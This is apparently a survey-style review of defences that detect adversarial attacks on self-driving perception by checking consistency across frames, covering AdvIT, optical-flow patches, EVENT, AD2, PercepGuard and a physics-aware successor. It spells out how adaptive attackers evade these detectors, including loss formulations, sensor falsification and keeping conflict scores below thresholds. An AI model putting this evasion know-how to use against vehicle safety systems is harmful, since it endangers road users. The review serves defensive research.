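Here $I(x,y,t)$ is the brightness at position $(x,y)$ in frame $t$. Many pixels have the same brightness, so many different motions satisfy this condition. Classical methods therefore also require neighbouring pixels to move in similar ways, and the calculation is often slow. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) describes the shift to neural networks that take two frames and output the flow directly, typically in real time.

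A program can then use the flow to warp the earlier frame, moving each pixel along its displacement. The result resembles the later frame but consists entirely of pixels from the earlier one.

### AdvIT

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, built an attack detector on this idea. It protects a model, such as an object detector, in four steps:

1. A flow network estimates the motion from each of $k$ earlier frames to the newest frame.
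2. AdvIT adds a little random noise to each flow and warps the earlier frames, which produces $k$ pseudo-frames.
3. The protected model processes the newest frame and every pseudo-frame.
4. AdvIT scores how well the outputs agree, and flags the newest frame if the agreement is poor.

If an attacker has added noise to the newest frame, that noise is missing from the pseudo-frames, so the model's outputs differ.

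The score depends on the task. For object detection, AdvIT takes each box in the pseudo-frame, finds the box in the newest frame that overlaps it most, and averages these overlaps. If the pseudo-frame has four boxes and each overlaps its counterpart by 0.9, the score is 0.9. If an attack hides one of the objects and no other box overlaps its position, the score falls to 2.7/4, or 0.68.

But this score ignores class labels, so it stays at 0.9 if an attack turns "car" into "person" without moving the box. It also stays at 0.9 if an attack adds a fifth, false box, because the average covers only the boxes in the pseudo-frame. The score can therefore miss both pure misclassification and creation attacks. A different score could include labels and extra boxes, but counting extra boxes could cause false alarms when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, since the pedestrian is also missing from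 earlier frames.

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT on object detection, human pose estimation, action recognition and semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. They report detection rates above 95% and running times of 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. At 30 frames per second, 12 new frames arrive before a decision that takes 0.4 seconds.

All the attacks in Xiao and colleagues' detailed results are digital, and the main tests limited the noise to a magnitude of 8 on a scale of 255. Some attacks had extreme targets, such as making the segmentation network output the words "ICCV 2019" across the street scene. AdvIT reached an AUC of 100% on segmentation, but an output like that is easy to tell from a normal one. AdvIT also did well when the earlier frames contained noise computed separately for each frame. Its lowest AUC in that test was 97%, when it used one earlier frame to detect attacks that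 hid people from an object detector. With five earlier frames, the AUC rose to 100%.

Stronger noise made attacks on object detection harder to detect:

| Noise limit (of 255) | One earlier frame | Three earlier frames | Five earlier frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 88.3% | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| 32 | 83.5% | 91.2% | 95.2% |

These figures are AUCs. Using more earlier frames recovers most of the loss, but the trend suggests that physical attacks may be harder to detect, because stickers can change pixels by far more than 32 levels.

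### The adaptive test

Xiao and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about AdvIT. This attacker looks for noise $E$ that produces the target output $Y$ on the newest frame $X_t$ and on the pseudo-frames as well, by minimising

$$\ell\big(g(X_t+E),Y\big)+\frac{1}{30}\sum_{z=1}^{30}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell\big(g(\hat X_{i,z}),Y\big)$$

$$\hat X_{i,z}=\mathrm{warp}\big(R(X_{t-i},\,X_t+E)+\alpha_z,\;X_{t-i}\big)$$

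$g$ is the protected model, $\ell$ measures how far its output is from the target, and $R$ is the flow network. $\alpha_z$ is the random noise that AdvIT adds to the flow. The attacker cannot predict this noise, so the attack averages over 30 random draws, as in EOT. The attack barely changed the detection rate. Adversarial noise designed for one flow network also transferred poorly to others, so keeping the choice of network secret could help a defender.

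This test is stricter than those many detectors of the time received, but it gives the attacker little control. In the formula for the pseudo-frame, $E$ appears only inside $R$, and the earlier frame $X_{t-i}$ is fixed. The attacker can therefore move old pixels to the wrong places but cannot recolour them. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign, however, changes the earlier frames too.

### Why a printed patch is different

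For example, a bright object three pixels wide might move one pixel to the right in a row of six pixels. In the first case, an attacker adds faint digital noise to the newest frame. In the second, the object has a dark printed stripe down the middle.

| | Earlier frame | Newest frame | Pseudo-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital noise | 10, 80, 80, 80, 10, 10 | 13, 7, 83, 77, 83, 7 | 10, 10, 80, 80, 80, 10 |
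| Printed stripe | 10, 80, 20, 80, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 80, 20, 80, 10 | 10, 10, 80, 20, 80, 10 |

The noise is absent from the pseudo-frame, but the stripe is present because the flow carries it along with the surface. If the stripe makes the model output a wrong label, it will probably do so for both the real frame and the pseudo-frame, and AdvIT will find that the outputs agree.

Man and colleagues raise this objection against AdvIT, which they regard as limited to noise of bounded size. They compared their own detector, PercepGuard, with two other methods but not with AdvIT, so they did not measure such a failure. Their reasoning is sound for a patch that works reliably. AdvIT might still detect a fragile patch, because warping and random flow noise distort the pattern slightly, much as VG's brightening alters it. However, EOT makes patches tolerate small distortions of this kind.

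### Patches that corrupt the flow

A patch can also attack the flow network. Ranjan and colleagues optimised patches to reverse the estimated direction of motion, by minimising the cosine of the angle between the flow with the patch and the flow without it. They pasted the patches into recorded drives at random positions and measured the end-point error, the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true displacements:

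| Flow network | No patch | Patch covering 0.1% of the image | Patch covering 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 59.58 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 12.52 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 |

The damage to the first two networks spread far beyond the patch. One patch covering about 0.5% of the image disturbed the estimated optical flow over roughly half of it. A patch optimised on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together barely affected two classical methods. Ranjan and colleagues printed that patch and filmed it in a real scene, where it disrupted FlowNetC with or without camera motion. The effect disappeared when a person stood in front of the patch.

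Earlier work blamed optical flow networks' vulnerability to adversarial patches on the encoder-decoder design, in which a network compresses the image and then expands it again. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) gives a counterexample, FlowNetS, which has the same design but withstands the patches. FlowNetS lacks the correlation layer that FlowNetC uses to match small regions of one frame with regions of the next. A repetitive pattern matches itself in many places, and the regions FlowNetC compares are only 31 pixels wide, too small to include much of the surroundings that would show which match is correct.

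Their evidence for this explanation is good. A plain striped patch, drawn by hand without optimisation, raised FlowNetC's error from 11.50 to 46.12 at the worst position in the image. After they widened the regions to 103 pixels and improved the training, the same patch raised the error only from 9.95 to 13.08.

This matters for AdvIT because Xiao and colleagues used FlowNet 2.0, listed above as FlowNet2. It is unclear how vulnerable this network is. A patch covering 2.1% of the image more than tripled its error in tests by Ranjan and colleagues, but raised it by only 23% in tests by Schrodi and colleagues, even at the worst position. The hand-drawn stripes more than doubled the error, so the optimised patch used by Schrodi and colleagues was evidently not the strongest possible.

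A badly wrong flow scrambles the pseudo-frame, which makes the model's outputs inconsistent and causes AdvIT to raise an alarm. An attacker could therefore more easily use a patch that corrupts the flow to cause false alarms whenever a car passes it than to hide an attack. Hiding an attack requires a particular wrong flow. Schrodi and colleagues could make flow networks output any flow they chose, but only by digitally altering whole images, with access to those images and to the network's weights.

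Removing the patch before estimating the flow has worked poorly. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) tested two defences that search for blocks with unusually sharp changes of colour and darken them or paint them over. Ordinary street scenes also contain sharp edges, so the defences damaged clean images. With GMA, one of the most accurate flow networks in the test, the error on clean images rose from 0.61 to 1.55 with one defence and 1.39 with the other. Attackers who knew the defences could make smoother patches that escaped them. Every network except FlowNetC was less robust with the defences than without them. A designer who needs reliable flow would do better to choose a network that matches large regions, or a classical method.

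### Predicting the next image with a recurrent network

A network can also predict the next image without computing flow. *EVENT* (Aivatoglou, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2023) trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, on recorded drives. The network takes five frames, each shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and predicts the sixth. The program then compares the prediction with the real image using the average squared difference between pixels and a similarity index based on brightness, contrast and structure.

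The simulated attacker replaced whole frames with blank ones (black, white or randomly coloured) or with real frames from 150 frames earlier. EVENT detected every blank frame in all three sets of recordings, and 45 of the 48 old frames. Each decision took about 0.043 seconds.

Its false alarms were a bigger problem. It wrongly flagged 5% of normal frames from the collection used for training, 12% from a different car, and 47% from a camera pointing down at tram tracks. Aivatoglou and colleagues set the alarm threshold for each collection using its first tenth, and they suggest that the start of a trip may not represent the rest. The second car's camera recorded 6 frames per second, so a 12% rate means a false alarm every 1.4 seconds on average.

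EVENT is suited to detecting an attacker who cuts off or replays the camera's signal, but it is unlikely to detect a patch. A stop sign 60 pixels wide in an image 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to about two pixels wide in EVENT's 4,096-pixel frames. Even if the prediction were wrong by half the brightness scale on all four of the sign's pixels, the average squared error would be 4 × 0.25/4,096, or about 0.0002. Replacing a mid-grey frame with a black one produces an error of 0.25, about a thousand times larger. The patch would also be in the five input frames, so the network could learn to expect it.

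### Comparing outputs from frame to frame

It is cheaper to leave the pixels alone and compare only what the model outputs. Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, label every frame of a video separately and count the frames whose label differs from both neighbours:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n}\big[f(n-1)\ne f(n)\ \text{and}\ f(n+1)\ne f(n)\big]$$

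$f(n)$ is the label of frame $n$, $T$ is the number of frames, and the bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. For the labels "stop, stop, yield, stop, stop", $\alpha$ is 1/5. Simple thresholds on $\alpha$ separated 200 clean videos of human actions from 200 digitally attacked ones. A sticker would rarely trigger this rule. If the wrong label lasts for two frames, each agrees with a neighbour and $\alpha$ is zero, and a sticker's wrong labels usually last much longer because the view changes so little between frames.

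Li and Velipasalar take the opposite approach and look for disagreement that lasts. They run an object detector on each frame and on a copy with fewer colour levels, then score how well the two sets of boxes match. In principle, a mismatch counts only if it persists for the tracker's reserved age, but their experiment required only three frames because tracker hijacking can succeed in about that many. The 2021 conference version of the paper lists Chai, Lu and Velipasalar as authors.

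With the new score for comparing boxes, accuracy against optimised digital noise rose from 72.1% for single frames to 85.4% for three frames. With an older score, it rose from 67.6% to 80.8%. Using three frames added about 13 percentage points with either score, and the new score added about 4.5.

Looking for a persistent mismatch makes sense for a printed patch, which stays in place as the camera approaches, but the comparison within each frame is weak. The best setting reduced each colour from 256 levels to 128, which shifts a value by about one step. That can disrupt faint noise but leaves a black and white sticker almost unchanged, so the boxes would probably match in every frame and the method would find no mismatch.

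### AD2: three cameras and two frames

An end-to-end driving network may have no boxes or labels to compare, so *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compares features, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image. Its attack detector takes overlapping images from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments.

A small image network turns each of the six images into 64 numbers. A spatial attention module then compares the three cameras, and a temporal attention module compares the two moments. Attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others, and the weights depend on how the lists relate to one another, so the network can learn which combinations are normal. A final layer labels the current images as clean or as one of three attacks:

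- Poltergeist is a sensor attack that uses sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser and blur the image.
- ESIA uses electromagnetic signals to add coloured strips to the image.
- SNAL is a digital attack that adds faint noise so that object detectors report ghost objects.

Sahu and colleagues simulated all three by altering the camera images in CARLA. None involves a printed object, a screen or a projection in the scene.

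They first measured the attacks' effect on two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic. The attacks affected the cameras but not the other sensors. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100, and Interfuser scored 74.2 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

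The simulation ran at 20 steps per second. The table gives the scores when the attack altered every step, every fourth or every eleventh:

| Attack | Transfuser: every step | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every step | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Electromagnetic (high severity) | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |
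| Ghost objects (noise limit 8 of 255) | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |

Continuous blur clearly ruins both agents' driving, but the other results are erratic. Interfuser, for example, scored 100 when the electromagnetic attack altered every eleventh step, higher than its score with clean images. Many scores are exact products of the penalties, such as 60 for one collision with a vehicle, 36 for two and 21.6 for three. Each score therefore probably comes from a single run, in which one unlucky encounter makes a large difference. Under continuous electromagnetic attack, Transfuser committed no violations but scored only 0.3 because the car completed about three metres of the route.

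To train and test their attack detector, AD2, Sahu and colleagues recorded pairs of moments with every combination of clean and attacked images. They trained it on 11,210 pairs from one route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. AD2 labelled every test pair correctly. CyberDet, an earlier network designed for image classification, labelled 98.1% correctly and had about 21 times as many parameters. AD2 takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.26 for CyberDet.

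A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,780 clean pairs could have an actual false positive rate of about 0.17%, even if the pairs are independent. At 20 decisions per second, that would be a false alarm every 30 seconds.

It is also doubtful how much of AD2's result comes from consistency between frames. AD2 was trained and tested on the same three attacks, each of which leaves a characteristic mark on the image. It correctly labelled pairs in which both moments were under attack, so it did not depend on a sudden change between them. CyberDet's 98.1% also suggests that the images are mostly recognisable without AD2's comparisons. Testing AD2 on an attack left out of training would show whether it has learned what normal sequences look like or only what these three attacks look like.

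Sahu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. They argue that such an attacker would need very precise sound or radio signals, which is plausible for the two sensor attacks but does not apply to the digital attack. A printed patch would pose a different problem because it is a real surface, so it appears in the right place in every camera that covers it and moves normally between frames.

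### What each method predicts

The methods check different properties for consistency between frames, so different attacks disturb them. The evaluations used altered image data rather than printed objects, so the last column gives the likely result for a printed patch whose effect is steady from frame to frame.

| Method | What should match | Attacks that disturb it | Steady printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
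| AdvIT | The model's outputs for the newest frame and for pixels warped from earlier frames | Noise computed separately for each frame | The patch is in both images, so the outputs agree |
| EVENT | The pixels of the real and predicted images | Blank frames and most old frames | Too small to affect the error much |
| Jia, Wei and Cao | The labels of neighbouring frames | Wrong labels that last one frame | The label does not change |
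| Li and Velipasalar | Boxes in each frame and in a copy with fewer colours | Faint noise that lasts several frames | Survives the loss of colours |
| AD2 | Features from three cameras and two moments | The blur, strips and ghost-object noise used in training | Consistent across cameras and time |

This kind of check can detect an attack from a screen or projector more easily than one from a printed patch. When the displayed picture changes, AdvIT's pseudo-frame still contains the old one, so the model's outputs for the pseudo-frame and the real frame will differ if only one of the two pictures fools the model. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the picture constant, but then needs a pattern that works over the camera's whole approach.

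## Checking whether an object moves like the thing it is labelled

PercepGuard, an attack detector that Man and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether an object's motion fits its label, so it can detect a wrong label even when that label never changes. It infers a class from the object's bounding boxes, without using the pixels, and compares that class with the object detector's label. The same check can therefore work against a sticker, a screen, a projection or interference with the camera.

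Comparing an object's label with its track is useful because the label depends on the object's appearance, while the track depends mainly on the positions of its bounding boxes, so an attacker who changes the label does not automatically change the track to match.

### Inferring a class from the track

In PercepGuard, $b_i=(x_i,y_i,h_i,w_i)$ stands for the centre, height and width of the box in frame $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A recurrent network processes the boxes in order:

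$$g_i=R_\theta(b_i,\,g_{i-1}),\qquad c'_i=\arg\max_c\,C(g_i)_c$$

Here $g_i$ is a list of numbers that summarises the track so far. The function $R_\theta$, with learned weights $\theta$, updates the summary with each new box, and $C$ turns it into a probability for every class. Once the track reaches a minimum length, PercepGuard raises an alarm whenever the most likely class $c'_i$ differs from the object detector's label.

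The network learns typical tracks from BDD100K, a large collection of American dashcam videos. In these videos, cars appear mostly near the centre of the image and pedestrians to the sides, more often on the right, where the pavement is closer. A car that starts at the centre tends to stay there over the next five frames, while a pedestrian who starts there tends to drift outwards as the camera approaches.

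For example, suppose a car follows 12 metres behind another at 30 miles per hour, and its camera records five frames per second. A patch makes the object detector label the car ahead "person". A real pedestrian stands 25 metres away, three metres to the right of the following car's path. Assume an object's share of the image is its size divided by its distance. The boxes below follow from this geometry, but the network's probabilities are invented.

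| Frame | Car labelled "person": centre $x$, height × width | Real pedestrian: centre $x$, height × width | Class probabilities from the car's track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.125 × 0.150 | 0.62, 0.068 × 0.020 | Car 55%, person 25% |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.125 × 0.150 | 0.63, 0.076 × 0.022 | Car 64%, person 18% |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.125 × 0.150 | 0.65, 0.087 × 0.025 | Car 73%, person 11% |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.125 × 0.150 | 0.68, 0.100 × 0.029 | Car 80%, person 7% |
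| 5 | 0.50, 0.125 × 0.150 | 0.71, 0.119 × 0.035 | Car 85%, person 4% |

The car's box is wider than it is tall and does not move or change size. The pedestrian's box is tall and narrow, grows by three quarters and moves to the right. With a minimum of five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm at the fifth, because the track matches a car's but the label is still "person".

### Tests in recorded and simulated video

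PercepGuard's false positive rate, the share of objects for which it inferred a class different from the true one, was 5% on clean BDD100K videos and 8% on videos from the CARLA simulator. Man and colleagues attribute the difference to the object detector, YOLOv3, which had been trained only on real images.

Accuracy levelled off after four or five frames. Man and colleagues equate five frames with 0.17 seconds, assuming a camera that records 30 frames per second. But both sets of videos have five frames per second, so the five frames in their tests spanned about 0.8 seconds. At 30 frames per second, an object moves only a sixth as far between frames, and a network trained on videos with the lower frame rate would underestimate its speed. A designer would have to retrain the network or give it every sixth frame, so the tests don't show that it can decide in 0.17 seconds.

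The team digitally added optimised patches to cars in BDD100K videos to make YOLOv3 label the cars "person". The images were 416 pixels wide. The detection rates below count only cars whose label the attack changed.

| Patch width | Unaware attacker: label changed | Unaware attacker: detected | Adaptive attacker: label changed | Adaptive attacker: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 83.5% | 99.6% | 73.3% | 98.7% |
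| 40 pixels | 89.4% | 100% | 80.5% | 90.3% |
| 60 pixels | 92.9% | 100% | 87.6% | 85.7% |

The adaptive attacker has the weights of both networks and adds a second goal to the optimisation:

$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta\|+\mu_1 L_{\text{label}}+\mu_2\Big[\max_{c\neq \bar c}P_c(B)-P_{\bar c}(B)\Big]$$

$\Delta$ is the change to the video, and $L_{\text{label}}$ measures how far the object detector's output is from the target label $\bar c$, here "person". $P_c(B)$ is the probability that PercepGuard's network gives class $c$ for the altered boxes $B$. The bracket becomes negative once "person" is the most likely class for the track, and then there is no mismatch. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ weight the two goals.

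A larger patch gives the attacker more control over the box as well as the label. In one video, the optimised patch changed the car's box from wide to tall and narrow without moving it. With the largest patch, 12.6% of all attacked cars were labelled "person" and also escaped detection. A patch 60 pixels wide gives the attacker a lot of freedom, since it would cover the whole back of most cars in the videos.

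The recurrent network itself is robust to small errors in the boxes. When Man and colleagues altered the boxes directly instead of attacking the image, more than 87% of 181 tracks kept their class until the overlap between the altered and original boxes fell to half or less.

SCEME checks whether each object fits its surroundings within a single frame. A single frame is often not enough to tell whether a label is correct. An object labelled "person" in the middle of the image could be a pedestrian crossing in front of a stopped car or a mislabelled vehicle on a motorway. PercepGuard detected 98% of attacks with 5% false positives, a better trade-off than SCEME achieved with the same object detector.

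### Why the car's own speed helps

A camera on a moving car records only relative motion. If the car ahead travels at 30 miles per hour and stays the same distance away, its bounding box stays still in the image, just as a pedestrian's would if both the pedestrian and the camera were stationary. The attacker therefore only needs to make the car's box tall and narrow for it to pass as a pedestrian's.

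The two cases differ in the speed of the ego-vehicle, the vehicle that carries the camera. An object's speed over the ground is the ego-vehicle's speed plus the object's speed relative to it. For the stationary pedestrian this is 0 + 0 = 0 miles per hour, and for the car it is 30 + 0 = 30, which is too fast for a person.

Man and colleagues added the ego-vehicle's velocity and the object's relative velocity to the four box measurements. Each velocity has three components, so the network now receives ten numbers per frame. The ego-vehicle's velocity comes from its speed sensors, and the relative velocity can come from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They trained this version on CARLA and tested it against an adaptive attacker with a 60-pixel patch who could also falsify the other sensors:

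| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks detected | Label changed and attack undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 72.7% | 24.8% |

The improvement from 85.7% to 99.4% can't be attributed to the velocities alone, because the lower figure comes from BDD100K, with five classes, and the higher one from CARLA, with three. The rows of the table are better evidence of what the velocities add, since they all come from CARLA. Falsifying the lidar data hardly helps the attacker, because a growing or shrinking box already shows much of the relative motion, but falsifying the ego-vehicle's speed removes information that the boxes do not contain.

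An attacker who controls all three sensors can combine a narrow box with a false low speed and a matching relative velocity, which leaves PercepGuard with no reliable measurement to check the label against. Its detection rate is then 72.7%, lower than the 85.7% it achieved on BDD100K without any velocities. Man and colleagues suggest that a network with more inputs is easier to attack when the attacker controls all of them. Such an attack would be hard to carry out, though, because a patch cannot change a speed reading and the speed-sensor attack they cite needs equipment within a few centimetres of the car.

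The velocities also limit attacks that cover a larger area. The team simulated a projector powerful enough to alter everything in view except the sky. PercepGuard detected 42.4% of these attacks on BDD100K without velocities and 96.9% in CARLA with them. On clean CARLA video, the velocities did not reduce false positives, which stayed at about 8%.

### Trials on the road

For the physical trials, the team mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a second vehicle fitted with a dashcam. In other runs, a projector on the second vehicle's dashboard shone images onto the truck. They drove in a car park by day and night, but used the campus street only at night because sunlight was too bright for both devices. In some runs they displayed ordinary photographs of people or stop signs, and in others they displayed patches optimised to get the truck labelled as a "person".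 An attack counted as effective if YOLOv3 output the wrong label in three consecutive frames.

PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks when it used the ego-vehicle's speed. It detected every false stop sign, since a real one would not travel along the road. It missed two photographs of people shown on the monitor, both while the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

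These trials show that the check can work with a real camera, real speed measurements and the unstable bounding boxes that physical attacks produce, but they are weak evidence about adaptive attackers. The published percentages imply at least 46 effective attacks out of at least 96 attempts, so the total of 45 probably counts only attacks that fooled YOLOv3. If so, only about six came from adaptive attackers. PercepGuard detected all six, but a detector that catches 61% of such attacks on average would also catch all six about one time in 20.

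The monitor was also too small to test the attacks that had worked best in simulation. At five metres, it corresponded to the 20-pixel patch, and PercepGuard had already detected 98.7% of adaptive attacks that used a patch of that size. Man and colleagues estimate that a 60-pixel patch would require a display of at least 120 inches.

### What later tests found

PercepGuard's false positive rate depends heavily on the test. When Man and colleagues trained it on CARLA and tested it on BDD100K, the rate was 17%. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a defence that checks several properties of each object, reports a rate of 23.3% in its own test of PercepGuard, though PercepGuard still detected 95.9% of the attacks.

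Yu and colleagues also tested whether the class inferred from the track was correct. It was correct for every attacked vehicle, but the network often classified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles, which reduced overall accuracy to 72.7%. The original attack tests could not have revealed this weakness because they altered only cars and trucks.

One cause was missing frames. A physical attack may make the object detector lose an object briefly, so the object seems to jump when it reappears. Suppose a cyclist rides across the camera's view at 5 metres per second and the detector misses three frames. The next box will be four times the usual distance from the last one. If the network treats the two boxes as if they came from consecutive frames, the cyclist seems to have travelled at 20 metres per second. Recording the time between boxes would remove this error.

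Attackers can also cause harm without changing the label. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person. The person holds up a patterned umbrella, which makes the tracker's box shrink, so the drone flies closer to restore the box to its earlier size. The object is correctly labelled as a person, so PercepGuard has no false label to detect.

The researchers tested the attack by adding the pattern to recorded drone video. PercepGuard, using the last ten boxes, raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases on average across four trackers, because the attack had distorted the boxes. When the optimisation also required the boxes to have a person's proportions, the alarm rate fell to 2.8%, compared with 0.7% for normal tracking. This requirement weakened the attack very little: its score fell from 78.7% to 76.8% on the most vulnerable tracker and rose on two others.

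*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that exploits a similar gap. The attack uses lidar to shift an object's boxes slightly, so that the self-driving car predicts the wrong path for that object. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. A small shift can change a predicted path without making a car's track resemble that of another class.

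*Spatiotemporal Consistency* (Muller, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include the whole PercepGuard team, is subtitled "A Universal Defense Against Attacks on Autonomous Systems". PercepGuard can work against many ways of changing a label, but it is not universal because it cannot work against attacks that leave the label correct.

### Measuring the conflict between motion and appearance

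PercepGuard gives a yes-or-no answer, so it treats a narrow disagreement like a wide one. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that measures the size of the disagreement and uses it to decide whether to replace the label. The method combines a track with the visual features the object detector has already computed inside each box.

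It describes the object's motion at time $t$ with nine numbers:

$$s_t=(x,\,y,\,l,\,w,\,h,\,v_x,\,v_y,\,a_x,\,a_y)$$

The method uses the object's position on the ground, its length, width and height, and its velocity and acceleration in two directions. It therefore needs a three-dimensional box, which software must estimate if the car has only a camera.

The network encodes this state twice, once for slow motion and once for jitter, the small jumps in a box's position that an attack often causes:

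$$\gamma_{\text{low}}(s_t)=\big[\cos(2\pi M_{\text{low}}s_t),\,\sin(2\pi M_{\text{low}}s_t)\big]$$

$$\gamma_{\text{high}}(s_t)=\big[\cos(2\pi M_{\text{high}}s_t),\,\sin(2\pi M_{\text{high}}s_t)\big]$$

The matrix $M_{\text{low}}$ contains small multipliers and $M_{\text{high}}$ contains larger ones. If a box jumps by 5 centimetres, a multiplier of 0.1 per metre turns the angle inside the cosine by 1.8 degrees, while a multiplier of 5 per metre turns it by 90 degrees. The jump therefore barely affects the code from $M_{\text{low}}$ but greatly changes the code from $M_{\text{high}}$. Each code covers a single moment, and later layers compare the codes over time.

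The network uses each code to select visual features that fit the motion. On a clean track the two selections should be similar. If they differ, the network feeds the difference back into its visual features, and after three such layers it outputs two sets of class probabilities, $P^{\text{vis}}$ from appearance and $P^{\text{kin}}$ from motion. Liu and colleagues call the conflict between them an energy:

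$$E_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_t^{\text{kin}}\,\|\,P_t^{\text{vis}}\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_t^{\text{vis}}\,\|\,P_t^{\text{kin}}\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence that VG uses to compare a frame with its altered copy. VG keeps the smaller of the two directions, whereas this method adds them. The final label is

$$\hat y_t=\begin{cases}\arg\max_y P_t^{\text{vis}}(y) & \text{if } E_t\le\tau\\[2pt] \arg\max_y P_t^{\text{kin}}(y) & \text{if } E_t>\tau\end{cases}$$

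with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.2. Three invented cases with only two classes show how the rule works:

| | Appearance: person, car | Motion: person, car | Energy | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean car | 5%, 95% | 10%, 90% | 0.04 | Car |
| Car with an effective patch | 80%, 20% | 10%, 90% | 2.51 | Car, from motion |
| Car with a weaker patch | 55%, 45% | 40%, 60% | 0.09 | Person |

In the last case, motion and appearance favour different classes, so PercepGuard's rule would raise an alarm. But the energy is below the threshold, so the wrong label stays. This tolerance reduces false alarms, but an adaptive attacker can aim for an energy below the threshold.

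During training, Liu and colleagues lowered the energy of clean tracks and pushed that of attacked tracks above 0.9. They tested the method on three collections of driving videos, nuScenes, KITTI and BDD100K, to which they digitally added patches and simulated projections. The results below are for nuScenes with the largest patches, made by the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues:

| Defence | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False positives |
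|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 86.3% | 73.1% | 23.6% |
| PhySense | 91.5% | 86.5% | 8.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 93.5% | 92.1% | 4.1% |

The paper's main claims are that its method corrects more labels than PhySense (92.1% compared with 86.5%) and takes less time (19 milliseconds compared with 42). But Yu and colleagues, who developed PhySense, reported that it corrected 98.3% of labels on nuScenes with large patches. The two teams used different object detectors and patches, so both results may be accurate, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. PhySense also did better in one of Liu and colleagues' own tests, which used medium-sized patches from another attack on BDD100K. It corrected 91.5% of labels, compared with 85.4% for the new method.

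Liu and colleagues also tested whether a network trained with one object detector would work with others. They trained it with YOLOv8 on BDD100K, then attached it to Faster R-CNN and CenterNet without retraining. Across three attacks and three video collections, it corrected 71.3% to 81.6% of labels, with false positive rates of 7.1% to 12.8%. On BDD100K with the sticker method, switching from YOLOv8 to Faster R-CNN reduced the correction rate from 92.8% to 78.9% and raised the false positive rate from 3.9% to 8.9%. They call the drop small, but it would give a car maker that changed its object detector good reason to retrain the defence.

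### Adaptive attacks on the combined method

Three adaptive attacks, also simulated on nuScenes, targeted different parts of the defence. Smoothing the object's apparent path reduced the correction rate from 92.1% to 78.6%, minimising the energy directly reduced it to 72.4%, and suppressing the jitter code reduced it to 72.5%.

Liu and colleagues argue that a patch strong enough to change the label tends to make the boxes jump, while one that keeps the boxes steady tends to lose its effect on the label. The results partly support this, since the defence still corrected most labels. But the attacker had no control over the tracker, and nobody printed the patches. The false positive rate also rose from 4.1% to 12.5% under the attack on the energy. This increase is surprising because a patch on one object should not change the results for clean objects, and the paper does not explain it.

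It is also unclear whether the two codes work as intended. Liu and colleagues write that the jitter code mainly prevents missed attacks and the slow-motion code mainly prevents false positives, but their results for the sticker method suggest the opposite. Without the jitter code, the network missed 11.0% of attacks and had 23.0% false positives. Without the slow-motion code, it missed 13.2% and had 21.5% false positives. Both codes are still useful, since the full version missed only 3.5% of attacks.

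### What motion cannot distinguish

Stop signs and speed limit signs produce almost identical tracks, and in the CARLA tests PercepGuard had a single class for all traffic signs, so it could not have detected the stickers that turned "Stop" into "Speed Limit 45". Man and colleagues argue that broad classes are enough for safety because cars, buses and trucks behave alike. That argument is reasonable for vehicles but not for signs, where the exact label determines whether the car should stop.

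PercepGuard can detect a false stop sign displayed on a moving truck, but a picture on a wall that the object detector labels "stop sign" stays still, as a real sign would. The street-art attacks on production cars would therefore produce plausible tracks.

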